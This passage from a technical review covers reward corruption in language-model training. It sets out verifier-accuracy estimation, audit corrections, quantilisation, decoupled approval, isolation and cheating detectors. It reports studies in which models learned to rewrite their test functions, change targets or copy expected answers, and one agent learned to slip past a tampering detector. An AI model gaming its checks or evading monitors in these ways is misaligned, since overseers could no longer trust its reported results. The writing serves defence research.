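Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The correlations are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which correspond to agreement on 74, 66 and 62 percent of responses. An engineer who sees only these figures calculates

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8,$$

and concludes that the first checker is 90 percent accurate. With 10,000 responses, this estimate is typically off by about 0.8 percentage points.

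If the first checker is the verifier used in training, the engineer now knows that a tenth of its rewards are corrupt and can work out how often the model is right. If the verifier accepts 58 percent of the responses, the true share of correct ones is (0.58 − 0.10)/0.80, or 60 percent. Identifying particular false rewards is harder. If half of the responses are correct, a response that all three checkers accept has about a 99 percent chance of being correct. If only the first checker accepts it, the chance is 49 percent.

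The square root also has a negative solution. Checkers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree as often as checkers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because reversing every verdict leaves the agreements unchanged. Choosing the positive solution therefore requires assuming that the checkers do better than chance. The mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues have the same ambiguity, but here this mild assumption removes it.

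Test suites violate the assumption of symmetric errors, since they usually accept all correct programs and some wrong ones. Three checkers can generally still be enough without that assumption. If each checker has two error rates and the share of correct responses is also unknown, there are seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no verdicts have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies sum to one and so give seven independent equations. The assumption that the checkers' errors are independent is harder to drop.

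### When checkers share their mistakes

Suppose the same three checkers all give the wrong verdict on 10 percent of the responses, perhaps because a confident style misleads them all, and behave as before on the rest. Every pair agrees on the shared mistakes, so the correlations rise to 0.532, 0.388 and 0.316. The formula then gives the following results.

| Checker | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
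|---|---|---|
| First | 81% | 90.4% |
| Second | 72% | 82.9% |
| Third | 63% | 74.0% |

All three checkers have become less accurate, but the estimates are slightly higher than before. A fourth checker would add equations that might show the assumptions are wrong. But if the checkers are equally accurate and share a blind spot, their correlations are all equal, as they would be with independent errors, so the equations are still consistent.

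Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a finding that nine leading language models used as judges carry only about two effective votes. It comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who compared the judges' verdicts with known answers. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

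$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18,$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ the average correlation. Adding judges of the same kind would help little, since the formula never exceeds $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. In 51 percent of the wrong verdicts on these items, the judge made the same type of error, seeing a contradiction where there was none. An engineer without the correct answers would have counted these items among the most certain.

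Gupta and Joshi report that more sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11 percent of the gap between this panel and independent voters. Another method, which tries to model the judges' shared biases, beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study used the combined verdicts to train a model.

A checker that works on a different principle is less likely to share the judges' mistakes. In one surveyed study, models trained on their own majority answer only after the proof checker Lean had confirmed it. They averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers. However, Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a valid proof can still support a wrong answer if the original problem was translated incorrectly into that statement.

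### Using audits to correct training

Finding an error is useful only if engineers can then stop the model from learning it. They can remove the error at its source by re-examining the reference answers or repairing the tests, but this may be impossible when the verifier is itself a language model. Another option is to use a trusted verifier for some of the training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments. Using a trusted verifier at every tenth step was enough to reduce a plateau to a delay. Preventing a collapse required a trusted verifier at every second step, and the models still kept producing the trigger.

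Auditing single responses at random might work better for the same effort. If an audit cancels the reward for every error it finds, auditing half of the responses means that using a trigger brings a false reward only half the time. At that rate, the models in the earlier experiment didn't exploit the "python" trigger.

Moya and colleagues propose to use the audits more actively, by pushing the model away from the errors they find. The obvious approach is to adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the probability of the audited errors fastest. This can also make correct responses rarer, because the same parameters affect both. Their *projected audit correction* first removes the part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. Let $g$ be the gradient of the acceptance rate, which ordinary training follows, and $h$ the gradient of the probability of audited errors.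 Training then moves along

$$g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{g\cdot g}\,g\right),$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The expression in brackets is at right angles to $g$, so to a first approximation the acceptance rate rises as fast as it would without the correction. If the verifier accepts every correct response, accepted responses are either correct or errors. Whatever probability the correction takes from the errors must therefore go to correct responses.

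Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising the first makes correct responses more likely at a rate of 2 and accepted errors more likely at a rate of 1. Raising the second makes correct responses less likely at a rate of 1 and accepted errors more likely at a rate of 1. The gradient $g$ is (3, 0) and $h$ is (1, 1), and the correction changes only the second parameter. With λ = 4, the rates of change are as follows.

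| Method | Correct responses | Accepted errors | All accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +6 | +3 | +9 |
| With the direct correction | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| With the projected correction | +10 | −1 | +9 |

With a λ below 3, the correction would be too weak to stop the errors in this example from becoming more common, though they would do so more slowly than in ordinary training.

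The theorem behind the method assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model could produce, and that they are always right. It also assumes exact gradients and a correction that stays strong enough throughout training. Partial coverage can work if the audited errors resemble the others closely enough that suppressing them suppresses the rest. Choosing responses to audit at random helps, because the engineers can then weight the errors they find. If each accepted response has a one in four chance of an audit, counting every discovered error four times gives the right correction on average. If the chance is much lower, each discovered error counts so many times that a single batch of audits may push the model in the wrong direction. No weighting can make up for a kind of error that the engineers never audit.

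Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit task described earlier, where ordinary training left only 2.2 percent of the answers correct although the verifier accepted nearly all of them. With the correction, 97.2 percent of answers were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2 percent when a random quarter of them were. The second result is more useful in practice, because engineers who can audit every accepted response could use the audits themselves as the reward.

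The task is highly artificial. Moya and colleagues planted one obvious way to cheat, a hint in each prompt, and an exact rule decided which answers were correct, so the audits were never wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 30 percent correct responses, 30 percent accepted errors and 40 percent rejected responses. The model could therefore already solve the task, and the correction only had to favour one familiar behaviour over another. If a model rarely found a correct answer, the correction would have far fewer correct responses to reinforce. The method also needs many audits. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses in a run with a million of them takes 250,000 audits, whereas 299 would be enough to detect an error rate of 1 percent.

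## What the limits mean for defences against reward tampering

The audits above check a learner that exploits mistakes its verifier already makes. A learner with access to its verifier can also create new mistakes. In *reward tampering*, the learner's behaviour corrupts its reward by influencing the process that produces it, for example by overwriting the file that contains the tests.

Scoring a response again with an untouched copy of the verifier can distinguish tampering from a flaw in the verifier. The copy also accepts a wrong program that passed because the test suite was weak, but rejects one that passed because it had replaced the tests. There is no untouched copy of a human supervisor. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that maximises its user's satisfaction and learns to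 make the user easier to please.

Tampering also differs from poisoning by an outsider, who has to spend effort on every false reward. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible while making a chosen policy look best by a fixed margin. A learner that knows this can work out which true rewards the attacker may have changed, and pick the policy that does best in the worst of those cases. This defence doesn't carry over to tampering, because a learner that tampers has no reason to keep the changes small.

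### A corrupted fraction that grows with training

Robust estimators have guarantees only when the corrupted fraction ε stays below some limit. When a learner can tamper, ε is the share of its responses that tamper successfully, and training raises that share whenever tampering earns more reward than honest work.

Suppose a model either attempts a problem honestly and passes with probability $h$, or tampers and always passes. The earlier formula for random verifier errors applies, with honest attempts in place of correct answers and tampering in place of wrong ones. Youden's J is then $h - 1$, which is negative whenever honest attempts sometimes fail, so tampering takes over. How fast it spreads depends on $(1-h)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. While tampering is still rare, this ratio is about 2.4 if the model passes 15 percent of problems honestly and 0.23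 if it passes 95 percent. From the same starting share, tampering therefore spreads about ten times as fast on the harder problems.

The calculation assumes a fixed honest pass rate, but training may raise that rate quickly enough that the model rarely attempts tampering again.

### Models that could overwrite their evaluator

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all its tests. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

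Many responses rewrote the tests from the first step, but most added checks that their own programs failed. After about ten steps, the models went back to solving the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. After training, Phi-4-mini tampered in 99.9 percent of responses to test problems and Llama in 78.9 percent. When Wu and Tang removed access to the tests, the models solved only 1.2 and 1.9 percent of the problems. Two Qwen3 models ended up tampering in 75 to 79 percent of responses.

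Whether a model turned to tampering depended heavily on how much reward it could earn honestly. Phi-4-mini kept solving easy and medium problems honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still turned to tampering. In another test, Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. The lower they set the limit, the sooner tampering took over.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model gets one file with the numbers, the target and a space for its answer, and another file with the test. It can solve the problem, change the target to a number it can reach, or make the test accept any answer. The true reward is easy to compute with arithmetic, but training never uses it.

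Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to tamper. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the other six to imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice, but about 1.2 percent of these had passed by cheating. All six models hardly ever tampered at the start of reinforcement learning. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed near zero, but in two others tampering rose to a peak of 80 to 90 percent of responses. For those two, a guarantee based on the starting value of ε would soon no longer have held.

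The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. One of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B, almost always overwrote the test. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to tamper without demonstrations changed the target instead and never modified the test.

### Robust averages and weaker optimisation

An outlier filter can catch a program that awards itself 1,000 points when the maximum is 1, but not one that awards itself an ordinary pass. Another approach, called *quantilisation*, allows for some high rewards being false by having the agent avoid pursuing the highest one too hard. Everitt and colleagues analyse it in the setting where a Bayesian agent could lose almost everything because of two corrupt states. The quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there.

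Let $n$ be the number of states, of which at most $q$ are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so at least $(1-\delta)n$ states are on the list. In the worst case all $q$ corrupt states are on it too and are really worth nothing. The agent's expected true reward per step is then at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,n}\right).$$

A higher threshold raises the reward of the honest states on the list but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/n}$, which limits the regret per step to

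$$1-\big(1-\sqrt{q/n}\big)^2 .$$

With 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, the quantilising agent sets its threshold at about 0.955, which leaves at least 45 states on its list. Although it never finds out which states are corrupt, its regret per step is at most about 0.09, compared with up to 0.999 for the Bayesian agent.

The agent has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with a reading of 1. A learner that mostly takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states, so it picks the honest one half the time. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for environments where an agent can't stay in one state, but it has to evaluate every possible fixed policy,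 and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

Quantilisation works only if honest options with high rewards outnumber corrupt ones. Developers could apply the same idea to a language model by sampling responses before reinforcement learning and choosing at random among those that pass. If 10 percent of the responses solve the problem and 1 percent tamper successfully, the chosen response will be a tampering one 1 time in 11, or 10 times in 11 if the percentages are reversed.

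A related defence keeps the model close to good examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a model on Countdown-Code with a reward learned from demonstrations, a tenth of which showed cheating. The model cheated very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward. One likely reason is that the model cannot add to the demonstrations, so the corrupted share stays at a tenth throughout training. According to the paper, the method may not always prevent cheating.

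### Scoring an action the learner does not take

Uesato and colleagues looked for a training method that gives the learner no incentive to tamper, even if the tampering goes unnoticed. In *decoupled approval*, a supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its later consequences. The learner draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, the supervisor scores the other, and the learner trains only on that score.

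Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to the score the agent receives. An ordinary learner gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. If a decoupled learner presses the button 20 percent of the time, the button adds an average of 2 to the scores it receives for either action. It sees an average of 3 when it asks about working and 2 when it asks about the button, so it still learns to work.

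More generally, let $k$ be the action in question, $d(k)$ the supervisor's honest score, $c$ the amount that tampering adds, and π the policy. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[d(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

The two expectations at the end separate because the learner draws its two actions independently. The last one is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. Tampering therefore does not change the average update.

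Uesato and colleagues tested two decoupled agents in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the feedback, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. A standard agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. One decoupled agent tampered in 6 percent and earned 13.7. An agent trained on rewards it could not influence also disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, and earned 14.8. A network already trained on the true rewards supplied the scores instead of a human supervisor, so the untampered feedback was unusually good.

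The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the learner asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. It fails, for instance, if tampering raises the score specifically for questions about tampering. In Countdown-Code, an edited test file affects only the response that edited it, which is very far from what the proof assumes. If all responses to a prompt shared a single test file, an edit that made them all pass would give them equal rewards. Their advantages would then be zero, so training on that group would not reinforce tampering or anything else.

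### Keeping the learner away from its reward

If a model can't write to its test files, nobody needs to detect whether it has overwritten them. Isolation rules out the corrupted world, which detection would otherwise have to distinguish from the honest one. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the verifier read-only and separate from the files the model edits. Wu and Tang study a penalty based on the model's internal activity, but say restricting permissions is generally simpler.

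Their results also favour isolation. The table shows how often each model tampered when it had write access during the final evaluation, and how many problems it solved without that access.

| Training | Phi-4-mini tampers | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama tampers | Llama solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Write access, penalty from a judging model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
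| Write access, penalty from internal activity | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Models that had never been able to profit from tampering rarely tried it, even when the evaluation made it possible.

Isolation can be practical for programming tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which stricter graders for tool-using agents reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the rate of completed tasks. Another study repaired nine of eleven exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. But isolation protects only the reward channel, so a model can still learn to exploit a weak test that it can't edit. Uesato and colleagues also doubt that designers can always prevent a sufficiently general agent from influencing whatever produces its reward, especially when a person produces it.

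### Detectors that look beyond the reward

Several recent detectors use the model's text or internal computations to find undeserved rewards. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient that would make a given response more probable, using a small set of added parameters in five layers of the model. They compress this gradient into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint, and use a standard algorithm to sort the fingerprints of many responses into two clusters. A reviewer, which was a strong language model in the experiments, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the cheating. The method then scores every other response based on its distance from the two centres.

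The models in these experiments had not altered their verifier. In the mathematics and programming tasks, the prompt contained the solution in disguise, for example as a problem number. To find out whether a model had relied on this hidden solution, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the response was still correct. In a third task, a model could answer multiple-choice logic questions correctly by guessing, so a strong language model judged whether its reasoning was sound.

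A detector's F1 score is high only if it catches most of the cheating and most of its alarms are right. Fingerprints had an F1 score of about 80 percent on the logic and programming tasks. A language model that read the responses scored about 40 percent on logic and 10 percent on programming.

Another detector, TRACE, measures reasoning effort by cutting off the model's reasoning at various points and making the model answer immediately. A model that has copied a leaked answer can give it early, while one that has to work out the answer needs most of its reasoning. In the same comparison, TRACE scored about 60 percent on both tasks.

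Fingerprints became less accurate once more than 90 percent of responses involved cheating, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. So this method also depends on the corrupted fraction, and works best before cheating becomes dominant. Wang and colleagues used it at that stage to choose responses for further training in mathematics. The resulting model solved 37.1 percent of problems without relying on the leak, compared with 32.0 percent for a random choice of passing responses and 5.7 percent for uninterrupted reinforcement learning. A model trained without leaks solved 48.4 percent.

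Wu and Tang's detector needs no examples of cheating at programming. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about other subjects, in which one sentence describes taking a shortcut and the other describes doing the job properly. For example, one sentence might describe closing a customer's ticket without fixing the problem, and the other might describe fixing it. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence gives a *shortcut direction*. When they scored programming responses along this direction, a response with tampering scored higher than one without it about 97 percent of the time. The penalty from internal activity in the table uses this score.

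Broader tests are less encouraging. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report on a benchmark in which a language model had to find artificial cheating by programming agents. The model's F1 score, averaged over categories, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten runs instead of judging each alone. On hacks that the survey calls semantic, scores stayed between 0 and 0.4.

### What a detector knows that the record lacks

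These successes are consistent with the proofs of Moya and colleagues, which show that even a monitor that sees every response and every gradient can't be guaranteed to find accepted errors. Fingerprints can sort responses into two clusters from the training record alone, but the record doesn't show which cluster contains the cheating. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" for all accepted responses, as Moya and colleagues do in their proof about identification, would change neither the record nor the clusters. The reviewer identifies the cheating cluster by reading 32 responses, which is a small audit.

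The other detectors also rely on outside knowledge. The sentence pairs reflect a human judgement about what counts as a shortcut, and TRACE is based on the assumption that cheating takes less reasoning than honest work. Khalifa and colleagues can detect every case of cheating in Countdown-Code by comparing the files before and after, because cheating there always requires a forbidden edit.

A detector may therefore miss kinds of cheating that its outside knowledge doesn't cover. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on Countdown-Code, then gave them ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval collection, with a few visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed these tests, the share that cheated had risen from 3 to 38 percent, according to a judging model that agreed moderately well with human reviewers. The models now cheated by copying the expected answers into their programs.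 Comparing files would not have detected this, because no test file had changed.

The shortcut direction is more promising in this respect, because it came from sentences about other subjects and still worked on programs. But Wu and Tang tested it on only one exploit, rewriting a test function. A method that detects cheating only when it takes less effort would presumably miss a model that works hard to cheat.

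### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose it flags 95 percent of tampered responses and 5 percent of honest ones, and 1 percent of all responses are tampered with. The probability that a flagged response is really a case of tampering is

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.95}{0.01\times 0.95 + 0.99\times 0.05} \approx 0.16 .$$

In 10,000 responses, the detector flags 95 of the 100 tampered ones and 495 honest ones. If 10 percent of responses were tampered with, 68 percent of the alarms would be right. If 0.1 percent were, about 2 percent of the alarms would be right. An engineer who tests the detector on a set in which half the responses were tampered with would find 95 percent of its alarms correct and might expect the same during training.

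The alarms are still useful for choosing what to audit. When tampering occurs in 1 percent of responses, auditing 18 flagged responses gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, while random auditing needs 299 responses for the same chance. This holds only for tampering that the detector can recognise, so some random audits are needed to find the rest.

Using the alarms as a penalty is riskier. If every flagged response loses its reward, a tampered response earns 0.05 on average. For a model that solves 15 percent of its problems honestly, an honest attempt earns 0.95 × 0.15, or about 0.14, so honest work earns more. But if the model finds a form of tampering that the detector catches only half the time, that form earns 0.5, more than honest work, so training against the detector can teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

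Uesato and colleagues observed this with a detector trained on labelled episodes. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent that was not in its training data. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspicious behaviour, and ended any episode to which the detector gave a probability of tampering above 50 percent. The new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46 percent of its episodes.

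### Prevention by design or detection with audits

Results like this support the view that designers must prevent tampering and not rely on catching it. Uesato and colleagues agree that a detector that never missed a case would be sufficient, but they worry that the learner has a reason to find any gap and that more capable learners will find more. They therefore want training methods under which undetected tampering at least brings no advantage. Gupta and Joshi similarly note that engineers can use detection to learn when cheating has begun, but that detection doesn't stop it.

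Imperfect detection has reduced tampering in practice. Khalifa and colleagues cut the reward for a tampered pass from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the run. A tampered pass still earned more reward than a failure, but tampering fell below 20 percent of responses and the model's honest performance kept improving. The largest penalty also lowered cheating on HumanEval from 38 to 15 percent. Removing the cheating demonstrations before training worked even better, and the model almost never tampered and solved about 78 percent of problems. But removing them required a full audit of a fixed dataset, checking each demonstration once against the true reward.

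These results come from a task where comparing files catches every case of cheating, which is the most favourable situation for a penalty. Evidence from elsewhere is thin, as Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each with a single task or a few models. Prevention also has gaps, because making files read-only doesn't correct a weak test or protect a human supervisor from manipulation.

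The two positions disagree mainly about which defence to rely on. Where a program computes the reward, restricting access to it takes little effort, and in Wu and Tang's experiments this left far less tampering than any penalty did. Detection is then needed mainly for errors that restricting access can't prevent. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a model, and recommend combining detection with training methods that don't reward tampering. If the detector doesn't affect the reward, the learner has no incentive to evade it. This advantage shrinks if engineers keep retraining until the detector finds nothing, because they are then selecting for models that it fails to catch.
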